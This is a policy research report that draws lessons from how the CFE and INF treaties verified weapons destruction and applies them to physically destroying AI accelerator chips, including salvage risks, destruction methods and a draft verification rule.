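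States could keep any part that the protocol did not list for destruction. A tank's engine was not on the list, and several states insisted on the right to salvage aircraft wings. This lowered the cost of giving up a weapon, but negotiators had to get the list right in advance, as they would have to when deciding how to treat an accelerator's memory stacks.

Detailed rules can also miss something, so the protocol adds a general standard. Unless the protocol provided otherwise, states had to reduce weapons "so as to preclude their further use or restoration for military purposes". The American commentary calls this provision critical because it gave the other parties grounds to object if a state followed the listed steps in a questionable way.

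### Exceptions and their limits

States could remove some weapons from their counts without cutting them up in the normal way. The protocol limited how many weapons a state could remove by each method. Most of the percentages below are shares of the maximum number of weapons of that kind that a state had declared it would hold.

| Route | Limit for each state |
|---|---|
| Convert tanks to civilian vehicles | 5.7%, but no more than 750; or 150 if that is greater |
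| Convert armoured combat vehicles | 15%, but no more than 3,000; or 150 if that is greater |
| Shoot down combat aircraft as target drones | 200 |
| Use as targets on the ground | 2.5% of tanks and of armoured combat vehicles; 50 self-propelled guns |
| Use aircraft and helicopters for training on the ground | 5% |
| Put on display | 1%, or eight items if that is greater |
| Claim for accidents | 1.5% |

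The Soviet Union was the main supporter of conversion, and the caps fit its numbers closely. SIPRI's *Verification of the CFE Treaty*, by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, lists the Soviet ceilings as 13,150 tanks and 20,000 armoured combat vehicles:

13,150 × 0.057 ≈ 750

20,000 × 0.15 = 3,000

Poland, with a ceiling of 1,730 tanks, would have been allowed only 99 conversions by percentage, so it got the minimum of 150.

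States could convert a tank into a bulldozer, a crane, a fire engine or one of several other civilian machines. Workers first had to remove the turret, ruin the gun and cut away the front of the hull's top armour. The tank then stopped counting towards the state's holdings, even though the conversion was unfinished, because the Soviet Union wanted help in meeting the deadline. The other parties wanted to prevent half-finished tanks from piling up, so a state had to keep reporting each one until it finished the conversion, and had to destroy any it gave up on converting.

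The treaty capped drones at 200 for a different reason. A state shot down its own aircraft, probably over a test range, and the parties couldn't agree on a right to watch. They settled for a limit on the number, notification of the type and place, and documentary evidence within 90 days. The rules for accidents were similar. A state had seven days to report one and 90 days to send evidence, but didn't have to provide photographs, since many aircraft crash at sea.

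### How the methods became looser

States with a lot to destroy worried that the listed methods would be too burdensome, so they asked for a way to add others. Any party could propose a new procedure to the Joint Consultative Group, a committee of all the treaty's members, and the procedure needed the group's approval. On 11 May 1993 the Joint Consultative Group (1993) accepted several additions. The original rules stayed valid, and states could choose the new options where they were easier.

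| Part of the tank | Original rule for cutting | Easier options from 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Gun tube | Cut in two within 100 mm of the breech ring | Cut in two within 200 mm, or cut a slot at least 150 mm long within 1 metre |
| Rim of the turret hole | Remove two pieces | Remove one piece |
| Final drives | Cut out the openings on both sides | Cut out the opening on one side |

The new options required less cutting and probably weakened the standard only slightly, because a gun with a long slot near the breech is still useless and a tank needs both tracks. In 1996 the parties made a larger concession and agreed to let Russia count some tanks and armoured vehicles east of the Urals as disposed of after leaving them outdoors to decay. The treaty's inspectors had no right to visit that region.

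### How much the states destroyed

States had 40 months to finish their reductions, counted from 17 July 1992, when they began applying the treaty provisionally. Each had to complete 25% of them in every category within 16 months and 60% within 28 months. By the 28-month deadline, the parties had completed more than 70% of their reductions, according to *The Implementation of Conventional Arms Control Agreements* (Wallner, 1997).

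Wallner's total for the November 1995 deadline is 47,424 items, 95% of what the treaty required. Tanks (18,295) and other armoured vehicles (17,435) made up about three quarters of it. The rest were 9,349 artillery pieces, 2,096 aircraft and 249 helicopters. Inspectors had made 2,351 visits of all kinds by then and, apart from isolated cases, found no serious sign of violations.

Other sources give different totals, mostly because they stop counting at different dates. The Independent reported "some 50,000" for the same deadline. By the treaty's first review conference, in May 1996, the total had passed 58,000, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Dunay and Zellner, in *The Adaptation of the CFE Treaty*, give more than 60,000, with almost 4,000 inspections. NATO (2006) also gives more than 60,000, with more than 5,000 inspections.

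The dates don't fully explain the difference between the totals. If 47,424 was 95% of the obligation, only about 2,500 items were outstanding, yet the total rose by more than 10,000 in six months. Some of the increase came from countries such as Poland and Romania, which kept cutting weapons they no longer wanted. The later totals may also use a broader count. All the figures are for "reductions", so they include tanks that became bulldozers or museum pieces.

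Armies would have shrunk even without the treaty, because the Cold War had ended and many governments were short of money. The inspection agency's history therefore warns against crediting the treaty with every cut. The number of US weapons in Europe limited by the treaty fell from 12,846 in July 1992 to 4,718 in November 1995, largely because the United States was withdrawing its forces.

### Old tanks first

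The treaty counted all tanks equally, regardless of age, so governments destroyed their oldest equipment and kept the best. A state could do the same with its accelerators if an agreement counted only the number of chips.

Germany is the clearest example, because it had inherited the whole East German arsenal and had the second-largest obligation, after the Soviet Union's. *An Army Surplus* (Nassauer, 1995) describes how Germany met its quota of about 140 combat aircraft entirely with old MiG-21s and scheduled no MiG-23s, Su-22s or MiG-29s for destruction. It also scrapped T-54 and T-55 tanks before the more modern T-72s, which were easier to sell.

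States could also avoid destroying weapons by giving them away. NATO countries moved newer equipment to allies such as Greece and Turkey, which then had to destroy older weapons if the transfers put them over their limits. The United States transferred 1,994 tanks to allies and had contractors destroy 639 in Italy and Germany. Transfers to a country outside the treaty could leave the world with just as many tanks. Wallner calls disarming Europe by arming other regions "at best a morally questionable undertaking".

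### What it cost

Wallner reports an estimate of more than DM 100 million for Germany's reductions. Germany had 11,234 items to cut, according to SIPRI, so this would be at least about DM 9,000 each. The cost per item destroyed would be higher, because Germany gave away or sold so many. Nassauer cites DM 219 million for CFE destruction in the proposed 1995 budget alone, but this was planned spending and may have included work that Germany later avoided.

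Verification was also expensive. Papers of the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, list about DM 52 million for the defence ministry's verification organisation in 1991, and between DM 44 million and DM 46 million a year planned for 1992 to 1994. The four years would total about DM 186 million, more than Wallner's minimum estimate for the cost of the reductions.

Poorer states sometimes could not pay to destroy their weapons, or preferred not to. Belarus stopped destroying its weapons in February 1995 and said it would rather sell its surplus tanks. It resumed in October, after Germany promised help and the first technical assistance arrived, but by then it could not meet the November deadline.

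### Equipment beyond the Urals

The treaty's biggest dispute concerned weapons that the Soviet Union never presented for destruction. Before the signing, it moved more than 57,000 pieces of equipment east of the Urals, outside the area the treaty covered. No rule forbade this yet, but the western states worried that the Soviet army could quickly bring the weapons back.

The Soviet Union also reassigned tanks, guns and armoured vehicles that stayed in Europe to naval infantry, coastal defence units and the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated its nuclear missiles. It argued that the treaty did not cover this equipment. NATO answered that the treaty covered it anywhere in the treaty area, whichever unit owned it. Many states, including the United States, suspended ratification.

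On 14 June 1991 the Soviet Union made two pledges to settle the matter:

- A legally binding one covered the naval infantry and coastal defence units. They could keep up to 933 tanks, 1,080 artillery pieces and 972 armoured combat vehicles, and the Soviet Union would add the same numbers to its reductions elsewhere. It would make half of these extra reductions east of the Urals.
- A politically binding one covered the equipment that had already gone east. The Soviet Union would destroy or convert at least 14,500 items, made up of 6,000 tanks, 7,000 artillery pieces and 1,500 armoured combat vehicles, by the end of 1995.

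The 14,500 items were only about a quarter of what the Soviet Union had moved, and inspectors had no right to visit them. NATO countries had to rely on satellites, and the Soviet Union promised to do the work where satellites could see it.

Russia, which took over the pledge, had fulfilled only about a third of it by the deadline. Six weeks earlier, General Dmitri Kharchenko had told the Joint Consultative Group that Russia could not afford to finish on time. He added that weather and neglect had already made the equipment useless, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Destruction Commitments East of the Urals*.

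At the 1996 review conference, the parties accepted a version of Kharchenko's argument and moved the deadline to 2000. Russia could leave tanks and armoured vehicles outdoors with their hatches and engine covers open, and foreign experts could view them at their own expense before Russia scrapped them. According to NATO's 2006 statement, Russia met the obligation by mid-2003, about seven and a half years after the original deadline, and some 20,000 items in the east had been eliminated.

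After the Soviet Union collapsed, eight successor states inside the treaty area divided its weapons and obligations in 1992, but the reductions they declared that December fell 1,789 tanks short of the total required. Armenia and Azerbaijan were at war and declared no reductions. In parts of the Caucasus and Moldova, armed groups held some of the equipment, and Russian troops had left behind broken vehicles that no government would claim. The parties could not assign a destruction quota to weapons without an owner. In 2006 the NATO countries still listed uncontrolled or unaccounted-for equipment among the treaty's problems.

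In late 1995 Russia reclassified several hundred of its declared weapons as awaiting removal from the treaty area. Wallner points out that the treaty has no such category. Most of these weapons were in the northern and southern border regions, where Russia was over its limits.

### Russia's withdrawal

The parties signed an adapted treaty in 1999 to replace the limits on two alliances, one of which no longer existed, with limits on each country. NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia had withdrawn its troops from Georgia and Moldova. In December 2007 Russia suspended its participation, citing this refusal, as The Moscow Times' *CFE Treaty Frozen but Russia Ready for Talks* reported. Inspections of Russian forces ended, so the other parties could no longer check on the ground whether Russia was replacing the weapons it had destroyed with new ones.

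In March 2015 Russia also stopped attending the consultation meetings, according to Euronews (2015), and in November 2023 it withdrew from the treaty. NATO called it unsustainable for its members to keep to the treaty while Russia did not. The United States and Britain suspended their participation that year, and Turkey followed in 2024.

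## Physical methods for destroying an AI chip

The parts of an AI accelerator that its owner could not easily replace are far smaller than a tank's gun or turret. The hardware site TechPowerUp lists the H100's processor die at about 814 square millimetres. The die is less than a millimetre thick and weighs about 1.4 grams. An H100 server weighs 130 kilograms and its eight dies together weigh about 11 grams, so weighing the scrap would not reveal that they had been removed.

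### Which parts are worth saving

A salvager would want the whole package, because its processor die and memory stacks are already wired together. The package needs only a new circuit board, which many workshops can make. The old board's power circuits and connectors are cheap.

A package that no longer works may still contain useful parts. The processor die is the hardest to replace, but a loose die needs a new interposer. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025), in *Scaling the Memory Wall*, count more than 1,000 wires between the processor and a single stack of HBM3E, a recent generation of high-bandwidth memory. A circuit board cannot hold wires that close together, so anyone who wanted to reuse a die or a stack would need a plant that can bond silicon to an interposer.

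Memory stacks are easier to reuse than dies because they follow an industry standard, so a stack from one company's accelerator can work beside another company's processor. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Shenzhen broker priced a smuggled stack at about $4,000. That is more than five times what Epoch AI's estimate implies for even the largest common HBM3E stack, which holds 36 gigabytes. Nvidia's B300 accelerator has eight such stacks, so its memory alone could sell for about $32,000 at the Shenzhen price.

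An H100 server also contains four switch chips that connect its eight accelerators, and network cards that connect it to other servers. These parts can't train a model by themselves, but a state with hidden accelerators could use them to build a cluster.

### What salvage workshops can do

In July 2025, at least a dozen companies in Shenzhen, China, were repairing banned accelerators such as H100s and A100s, according to The Decoder's *Reuters says at least a dozen Shenzhen firms repair banned Nvidia H100*. One of them handled up to 500 chips a month and had a test area with 256 servers.

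Repairers and factories also move processors from cards other than the RTX 4090 to new boards. For *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), GamersNexus met repairers who take processors from dead boards and build cards with more memory than Nvidia's own versions. In 2025 TechRadar described a video of a Chinese factory line where robotic arms lift the processor off Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card and other machines solder it to a board designed for servers. Fox and Lion's *Chinese Factories Convert RTX 5090 Graphics Cards for AI* (2026) gives an estimate of thousands of cards a day, though the estimate rests on leaked footage. Even if the true number is much lower, destroying the board alone would achieve very little.

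A broken accelerator may still contain a working processor die. Patel and colleagues report that memory failures are the most common cause of GPU failure in large data centres. Inspectors should therefore require broken accelerators to be destroyed as thoroughly as working ones.

The evidence on high-bandwidth memory is weaker. In November 2026, The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* described a scheme to get round American export rules, which restrict memory stacks sold separately but allow some processors with memory attached. TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors* explains that a smuggler has packaging companies bond the stacks to an unwanted processor. Workshops in Shenzhen then heat the package until the solder melts and pry the memory off, warping or cracking many of the stacks.

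An earlier version of the trick, recovering HBM by desoldering it, allegedly involved Faraday, a Taiwanese chip design company. Its president denied the allegation, telling the Taipei Times, "It is impossible to recover an HBM unit through desoldering." SemiWiki's *Hei, where did you learn that trick Faraday?* reports that SemiAnalysis suspected the packages used weak solder that melted at a low temperature.

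A package built for disassembly can be designed to come apart easily, but Nvidia has no reason to design its packages that way, and makers of real accelerators fill the gaps under the silicon with hard resin. For *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300*, TechInsights removed a 12-layer stack from a real accelerator to slice and photograph it, so the stack didn't have to work afterwards. No one has publicly demonstrated recovering working high-bandwidth memory from a genuine H100 or Blackwell package. Treaty negotiators should still assume that a state could do it, because a well-equipped laboratory could practise on thousands of chips and tolerate a high failure rate.

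### Rules for destroying data

Many organisations already destroy electronics under official rules, but most of these rules exist to protect data. The best known is Special Publication 800-88, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The current edition, Revision 2, replaced a 2014 edition in September 2025, according to the software company Jetico. The guidelines define sanitising a device as making access to its data infeasible "for a given level of effort".

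Physical destruction is the option for devices that software cannot wipe. BitRaser, a software company, lists the accepted techniques as melting, pulverising, disintegrating, incinerating and shredding. A device counts as destroyed only when nobody could recover its data with laboratory techniques. NIST sets no particle size for chips and leaves such details to other standards.

*Policy Manual 9-12* (2014), from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, required staff to disintegrate solid-state devices, which store data in chips, into particles with an edge of about 2 millimetres. The current edition, NSA's *Storage Device Sanitization Manual* (February 2026), instead refers users to a list of approved machines. The 2-millimetre limit still applies to the list. NSA approves a disintegrator only if it can reduce any solid-state storage device to pieces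 of 2 millimetres or less, according to *Hard Drives vs. SSDs* by SEM, a company that makes these machines. NSA's evaluators test each machine on a random assortment of devices, under the rules in NSA (2021).

The NSA also accepts burning solid-state devices above 500°C. For volatile memory, which loses its contents without power, it accepts disconnecting the power and waiting an hour. High-bandwidth memory is volatile, so a stack worth thousands of dollars could meet the NSA's standard and still work.

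The 2-millimetre limit, by contrast, is stricter than a chip treaty needs. It suits storage chips, which pack data so densely that a small fragment might still hold something readable, but a treaty would only require that processor fragments be unusable.

The NSA tells staff to mix the debris, which makes it harder for a spy to reconstruct anything. Treaty inspectors, however, would want each batch kept separate until they had checked it against their list.

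### Rules for scrapping military equipment

American rules for demilitarising surplus weapons are closer to what a treaty needs, because their purpose is to prevent reuse. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 4160.28, Volume 2* (2022) sets out the rules, and the Defense Demilitarization Program Office's *Defense Demilitarization Procedural Guidance* (2022) gives practical instructions.

An item's classification determines whether workers must destroy all of it or only its "key points", the most important parts. They must destroy military electronics in the total-destruction class by cutting, burning, breaking, crushing or similar means, "as appropriate to preclude restoration for further use". The office prefers that the electronics be reduced to scrap but does not specify a particle size.

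The rules for other equipment are more precise. Workers have to cut an artillery barrel in two no more than a third of the way along from the breech. They have to break ceramic armour into "unrecognizable rubble" and cut specialised camouflage netting into pieces no bigger than 4 by 4 inches. Tanks that the army has used for target practice must still go through the full procedure, because the holes don't necessarily make them unusable. A treaty on chips could treat the processor dies and memory stacks as the key points and set a maximum fragment size for them.

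### Shredding and disintegration

A shredder has rotating cutters that tear equipment into strips or chunks. A disintegrator has knives on a rotor that keep cutting the material until the pieces are small enough to fall through a screen. Silicon is brittle, so it shatters in either machine.

Coarse shredding could leave something useful. Patel and colleagues report that SK hynix's HBM3 stores 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre. Each memory layer in an H100 holds 16 gigabits, so its area is:

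16 ÷ 0.16 = 100 mm²

An H100 memory stack is about 10 millimetres on each side, so a shredder that produced pieces several centimetres across could leave a whole stack on a piece of circuit board. The limit on piece size has to be smaller than the smallest part that anyone might want to reuse. The table shows roughly how many pieces different limits would produce from an H100's die and from one layer of its memory.

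| Largest fragment | Pieces of processor die (814 mm²) | Pieces of each memory layer (100 mm²) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 mm × 20 mm | 2 | 1, possibly intact |
| 5 mm × 5 mm | 33 | 4 |
| 2 mm × 2 mm | 204 | 25 |

Each 2-millimetre piece of the die would still have about 400 million of the die's 80 billion transistors. But the cuts would have severed the transistors' power supply and most of their wiring, and nobody has a way to rejoin the pieces. Pieces of 5 millimetres would probably be just as useless.

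Industrial electronics shredders can take a tonne or more an hour. At one tonne, that would be seven to eight whole H100 servers an hour, or about 60 accelerators. Disintegrating everything to 2 millimetres would be much slower, because the material stays in the machine until it fits through the screen. The heat sinks, thick blocks of copper or aluminium, would wear out the knives, so workers would want to remove them first.

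Inspectors can watch chips go into the hopper and fragments come out, but they can't see inside the drum, where a cheater might divert some packages through a false chute into a hidden box. Inspectors should therefore examine the empty machine before and after each run. They should also film both ends and sieve the output for pieces over the size limit.

Shredding circuit boards releases dust containing glass fibre and metals, so the site needs extraction, filters and masks. Small batteries on server boards can catch fire if the shredder cuts them. Recyclers would pay for the waste because it contains copper and gold.

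### Crushing

A hydraulic press can flatten a module in seconds, with much less dust than a shredder. But silicon can withstand a lot of even pressure and usually breaks from bending, so two smooth plates might crush the other parts on the board and leave the die with few or no cracks. The heat sink could make this worse by spreading the load. A press for chips should therefore have teeth or ridges that bend the package.

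Patel and colleagues explain that memory stacks have to be the same height as the processor beside them, so a press would reach both at once. It might not break both, because the memory sits near the edge of the package, where the pressure might be lower. Inspectors would need an X-ray or an acoustic scan to check for cracks under the resin.

Crushing leaves the module in one piece, often with a readable serial number, so inspectors could come back a week later and count the wrecks, as they did with tanks under the CFE Treaty. Crushing could also be a useful quick first step at the data centre, since a crushed module is much less tempting to steal on its way to a shredder.

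### Punching, drilling and cutting

A punch press makes a hole in seconds, and a drill press takes perhaps a few minutes. The tools are cheap and portable, and anyone can see and measure the result. But a hole or cut destroys only what it passes through.

An H100 package has the processor die in the middle and three memory stacks along each of two opposite sides. Five of the six stacks work. Sawing the package in half through the centre of the die, parallel to the rows of memory, ruins the die and would look convincing in a photograph, but it misses every stack, so all five working stacks could still be usable. Sawing through the centre at right angles to the rows instead cuts the middle stack on each side and leaves four stacks whole, of which three or four work.

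Cutting would be even less effective on a Blackwell package, because its two processor dies sit next to each other, with four memory stacks along each side. A cut between the dies could leave both dies and all eight stacks intact. The salvager would need a new interposer but would have all the expensive parts. The CFE protocol addressed a similar problem by banning cuts at an aircraft's assembly joints.

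To be sure of destroying an H100, a worker would need to punch seven holes, one through the die and one through each of the six memory stacks. A Blackwell package would need ten. The holes should be fairly large, because the die can work with some of its compute units disabled. Nvidia sells H100s with 132 of the die's 144 units switched on so that small factory defects don't matter. A 10-millimetre hole would remove about a tenth of the die, cut many of its power lines and probably crack the rest. A tiny laser hole near one edge would be less certain to destroy it.

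The parties would have to agree on a separate drawing for each type of accelerator, showing where the holes go. For an accelerator that a company had never sold, the state might have to reveal the package layout. Drilling also produces fine silicon and glass-fibre dust, though less than shredding.

### Incineration and smelting

Fire destroys data more reliably than it destroys chips. Silicon melts at 1,414°C, far above the 500°C that the NSA requires for incineration. At 500°C the plastics burn and the solder melts, and a bare die could drop out of the package looking undamaged. The die would probably not work, because manufacturers keep chips below roughly 400°C once they have added the copper wiring, but inspectors could not confirm this by looking at the ash.

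A furnace that runs too cool would help a salvager, because the solder on circuit boards melts at around 220°C and the Shenzhen workshops also begin by heating the package. Inspectors would need their own temperature sensors in the furnace and a record of how long the chips stayed above the agreed temperature.

Smelting is much more thorough. Copper smelters already take circuit boards to recover the metals, and run at about 1,200°C or more. That is below silicon's melting point, but silicon dissolves in molten copper and the smelting process turns it into slag, so nothing of the die or the memory survives. A large smelter handles hundreds of thousands of tonnes of material a year, so even millions of accelerators would add little to its workload.

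Inspectors cannot count accelerators in slag, however, so they would have to identify every package and keep it in sight until it entered the furnace. Large smelters are also busy sites with many entrances, and they often shred and sample scrap to assess its value before melting it, which creates more chances to divert chips.

Burning circuit boards releases toxic gases, including dioxins from the flame retardants. A proper incineration plant destroys these at high temperature and filters the exhaust, but an open fire at a remote site would poison the people nearby.

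| Method | What could survive | What inspectors can check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse shredding | Whole memory stacks, perhaps small packages | Size of the pieces, but not the number of chips |
| Disintegration to 2 mm | Nothing reusable | Size of the pieces, but not the number of chips |
| Crushing | Some dies or stacks, if the pressure is even | Number of wrecks and often serial numbers; cracks need a scan |
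| Punching, drilling or cutting | Every part that the tool misses | Number of wrecks, serial numbers and position of holes |
| Burning at 500°C | Dies that look whole but probably don't work | Temperature record only |
| Smelting | Nothing reusable | Almost nothing |

The methods that destroy a chip most thoroughly also leave the least evidence that it was there. Punching and smelting therefore work well together. Inspectors could take their time counting the punched packages before sending them to the smelter, and anyone who stole the shipment would get only scrap.

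### A draft end-point for an accelerator

A rule for AI accelerators in the form of the CFE protocol might read as follows:

1. The state presents each accelerator as a complete package on its board, with every processor die and memory stack in place. This includes stacks that the manufacturer switched off, and accelerators that no longer work. Workers may remove the heat sink and casing while inspectors watch.
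2. A package that has already come off its board counts only if inspectors can identify it by its cryptographic key or by a tag that they attached earlier.
3. The state reduces every die and every memory stack to fragments with no edge longer than 2 millimetres. Workers sieve each batch in front of the inspectors and put anything too large back into the machine.
4. Alternatively, the state punches a hole at least 8 millimetres wide through every die and every stack, and then melts the packages in a copper smelter. Inspectors check the holes before the packages leave and watch them enter the furnace.
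5. The owner may keep the heat sinks, server cases, fans, power supplies, ordinary processors, ordinary memory modules and storage drives.
6. Whatever the method, it must leave nobody able to use the accelerator again, or to use its dies or memory stacks in another one.

The first two paragraphs are meant to prevent the kind of doubt that the stacked tank parts in Poland caused. A pile of loose packages would be even harder to interpret, but repair workshops have them, so the rule needs some way to accept them.

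Paragraph 3 sets the limit at 2 millimetres because machines that meet it already exist and the NSA has tested them. The limit also works for every type of accelerator without a drawing of the package. If disintegration proved too slow, the parties could relax the limit to 5 millimetres, much as the CFE states relaxed their rules for cutting up tanks in 1993. They should not raise it to 10 millimetres, because a whole memory stack could then pass.

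Paragraph 6 copies the CFE protocol's general standard and extends it to cover the reuse of parts, which matters more for chips than it did for tanks. It also rules out blowing a chip's internal fuses or locking its firmware as methods of destruction, since either would leave the silicon intact.

The MIRI draft requires permission for salvage. Paragraph 5 would grant it in advance, but only for parts that any computer shop sells. Owners would probably object less to the treaty if they could keep a working server with empty slots.

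The draft doesn't mention the switch chips that connect accelerators to one another. The CFE states let owners keep tank engines, but a switch chip is more specialised, and a state hiding accelerators would need fast links to train a large model on them. If the aim is to lengthen breakout time, there is a good case for adding these chips to paragraph 3. Owners could reply that they need the same switches, and spares, for the accelerators the treaty lets them keep.

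## How missiles and bombers were destroyed under observation: INF and START

Inspectors cannot count chips that have been reduced to 2-millimetre fragments, so they have to watch the destruction to verify how many were destroyed. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let inspectors watch the destruction of missiles under the INF Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987. The treaty banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It took effect on 1 June 1988 and gave them three years to destroy the missiles, or 18 months for those with ranges up to 1,000 kilometres.

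They finished on time. NTI's *INF Treaty* lists 846 American and 1,846 Soviet missiles, 2,692 in all.

| Missile | Owner | Number | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pershing II | United States | 234 | Burned the fuel, then crushed the casing |
| Pershing IA | United States | 169 | Burned the fuel, then crushed the casing |
| BGM-109G cruise missile | United States | 443 | Cut in half lengthwise |
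| SS-20 | Soviet Union | 654 | Blew up most, launched 72 |
| SS-12 and SS-23 | Soviet Union | 957 | Blew up |
| SS-4 and SS-5 | Soviet Union | 155 | Cut up |
| SSC-X-4 cruise missile | Soviet Union | 80 | Cut in half lengthwise |

The INF Treaty set the limit at zero, which made cheating easier to prove than under the CFE Treaty. After May 1991, one photograph of a working SS-20 in a Soviet forest would have shown a violation. Most proposals for chips would let states keep some accelerators, so a photograph of an H100 would not by itself show a violation.

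The two countries also had to keep their forces roughly equal while they reduced them. A Soviet SS-20 carried three warheads and a Pershing II carried one, so the negotiators based the limit on warheads, according to Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the American inspection agency's official history. From the 29th month, neither side could keep more deployed launchers than it needed for missiles with 171 warheads, which allowed the Soviet Union 57 SS-20s. An agreement on chips could set similar interim limits in H100-equivalents.

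### The Elimination Protocol

The rules are in the *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems* (1987). A normal elimination went like this:

1. The owner moved the missiles to a declared elimination site. The two countries listed 12 sites at the start, eight of them Soviet, three in the United States and one in West Germany.
2. The owner gave at least 30 days' notice of the date. The other country announced its inspectors at least 72 hours before they landed.
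3. Immediately before the destruction, an inspector recorded the type and number of the missiles. If a missile was in a launch canister, the inspector could ask to look inside.
4. The owner destroyed the missiles by an agreed method while the inspectors watched.
5. The leader of the inspectors and a representative of the owner signed a report of what they had destroyed. The owner then had 48 hours to notify the change in its total.

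In step 3 the inspectors relied on a database that the two countries had exchanged when they signed the treaty. It listed the location of every missile, with dimensions, weights and photographs for each type, and both countries updated it every six months. The protocol didn't require inspectors to identify individual SS-20s, which was unnecessary because every SS-20 had to be destroyed. If only some chips had to be destroyed, inspectors would need to know which registered chip they were examining.

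Soviet inspectors still found small mismatches with the database. At Davis-Monthan Air Force Base in Arizona, they noticed that some cruise missile canisters were 20 inches shorter than the ones in the official photographs. On another visit, they spent about an hour asking why several training missiles looked different from one another. The American escorts explained that these missiles served different purposes, and the inspectors recorded the differences as notes without accusing anyone of cheating.

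The INF Treaty required each country to send inspectors to watch the other destroy its missiles, although a country could choose not to use its right to any other kind of inspection. According to the *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message from the President of the United States* (The White House, 1988), the aim was to keep the two countries in agreement about what had been eliminated and what remained. If one side had skipped a session, it might later have disputed the total.

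The United States sent 129 teams to Soviet eliminations in three years, or one for about every 14 missiles.

### Burning, cutting, blowing up and launching

The United States carried out its first elimination on 8 September 1988 at an army ammunition plant in Marshall, Texas. Workers bolted two Pershing IA stages to test stands and fired the motors until the fuel had burned away, while Vice President George Bush, a Soviet team and about a hundred journalists watched. Workers then crushed the empty casings. The protocol barred the owner from attaching instruments to a burning stage, because the readings could have helped it build better missiles. An inspector checked each stage for instruments and then had to keep it in sight until the fire was out.

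At Kapustin Yar in southern Russia, Soviet crews blew up SS-20s inside their canisters. Cruise missiles have light airframes, like small aircraft, so workers sawed them in half lengthwise and cut off the wings and tails. Many of the cuts had to avoid assembly joints, as in the CFE Treaty.

The protocol had separate instructions for each type of missile and its equipment. For the SS-20, these covered the missile, its canister, its launcher, its transport vehicle and the launcher's fixed shelter. The protocol required the United States to cut the chassis of its launchers in two, as the Americans had proposed. The Soviet Union had only to remove the missile equipment from the SS-20 launcher and cut at least 78 centimetres off the back of the chassis, so most of an expensive heavy vehicle survived.

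Each side could also destroy up to 100 intermediate-range missiles by launching them, but only in the first six months. The negotiators worried that a country would use the launches as flight tests, which the treaty banned. The protocol therefore required the owner to fire the missiles at least six hours apart at an existing target area. The owner could not use the missiles as targets for missile defences or collect flight data beyond what it needed for safety. The Soviet Union launched 72 SS-20s from Siberia, and the United States launched none.

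Each country could remove the fuel from 15 missiles and put them on permanent display instead of destroying them. If an accident destroyed a missile, its owner had to report the loss within 48 hours, and the other side could inspect the site.

### What the owner could take out first

Before a missile reached the elimination site, its owner could remove the nuclear device and guidance elements. This looks like a large loophole, because most of the missile's danger came from the nuclear device.

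The Reagan administration gave the Senate three reasons for accepting it. Destroying these parts would have been pointless while both countries could still make new ones. Warheads are small, so a ban on making them would have been extremely hard to verify. The United States also wanted to keep the nuclear material. The treaty was meant to remove a type of missile, and the number of warheads could stay the same.

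The guidance parts came up in a dispute years later. The United States built a target missile called Hera from old Minuteman II stages to test its missile defences. In 2000 and 2001, Russia objected that Hera was a banned missile, and according to Russian reports it used guidance systems from the Pershing II. The United States replied, according to NTI, that Hera was a research booster, which the treaty allowed. Russia objected mainly to Hera's range, but the salvaged parts made the missile look more suspicious.

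A chip treaty couldn't use the INF rule, because the parts an owner would want to remove, the processor die and memory stacks, are what the treaty would limit.

### Inspections before and after the destruction

The first inspections were baseline inspections, which ran for 60 days from 1 July 1988. Each side visited the other's declared sites to check the numbers in the database. The Soviet Union had declared 130 sites and the United States 31, several of them in allied countries. Elimination inspections also began that July.

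After a country emptied a missile base, the other side could make a closeout inspection to confirm that the country had removed the missiles and demolished the special shelters. It had to leave each shelter's ruined foundation visible to satellites for six months, or until inspectors had visited.

Short-notice inspections then made it risky to bring missiles back. Each country could make 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five:

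(3 × 20) + (5 × 15) + (5 × 10) = 185

The inspectors flew in and then named the site they wanted to see. Within one hour, the host had to stop any missiles or launchers from leaving the site, and within nine hours it had to get the inspectors there. They usually had 24 hours to look around. An hour is little time to hide a missile launcher the size of a large lorry, but it would be plenty to carry a few servers out to a van, so chip inspectors would need cameras or guards already in place.

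Inspectors could visit only the missile sites that the two countries had declared. Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, the first director of the American inspection agency, said in 1988 that "it's not an anytime/anywhere regime". The United States had also insisted on keeping inspectors out of missile factories to protect its secrets.

The United States used satellites to help check for hidden SS-20s. The Soviet Union kept its SS-25, a longer-range missile that the INF Treaty allowed, in garages with sliding roofs. Up to six times a year, the United States could ask the Soviet Union to open the roofs at one base so that satellites could see inside.

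### Portal monitoring at Votkinsk and Magna

The SS-25 caused a second problem at the Votkinsk factory, which had assembled SS-20s and still made SS-25s. The two missiles' first stages, canisters and railway wagons looked almost the same, so the factory could have kept making SS-20s and shipped them as SS-25s.

The negotiators settled on portal monitoring, which means permanent inspection of everything that leaves a factory gate. Up to 30 American inspectors lived beside the Votkinsk plant and watched the gate day and night. They could patrol the fence but not go inside. They measured and weighed any wagon big enough to hold a missile, and they could have a canister opened eight times a year.

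The Soviet Union could do the same at a plant in Magna, Utah, that made rocket motors for the Pershing II until 1987. The Americans built a two-mile double fence around the plant and a single exit road for large vehicles. Between 400 and 500 vehicles left the site each week, and Soviet inspectors could stop those carrying anything as large as a Pershing II's first stage.

At Votkinsk the inspectors also had an X-ray machine called CargoScan. The SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long and the SS-25's was 3.07 metres, so inspectors could tell the missiles apart by scanning the canister and measuring the stage inside.

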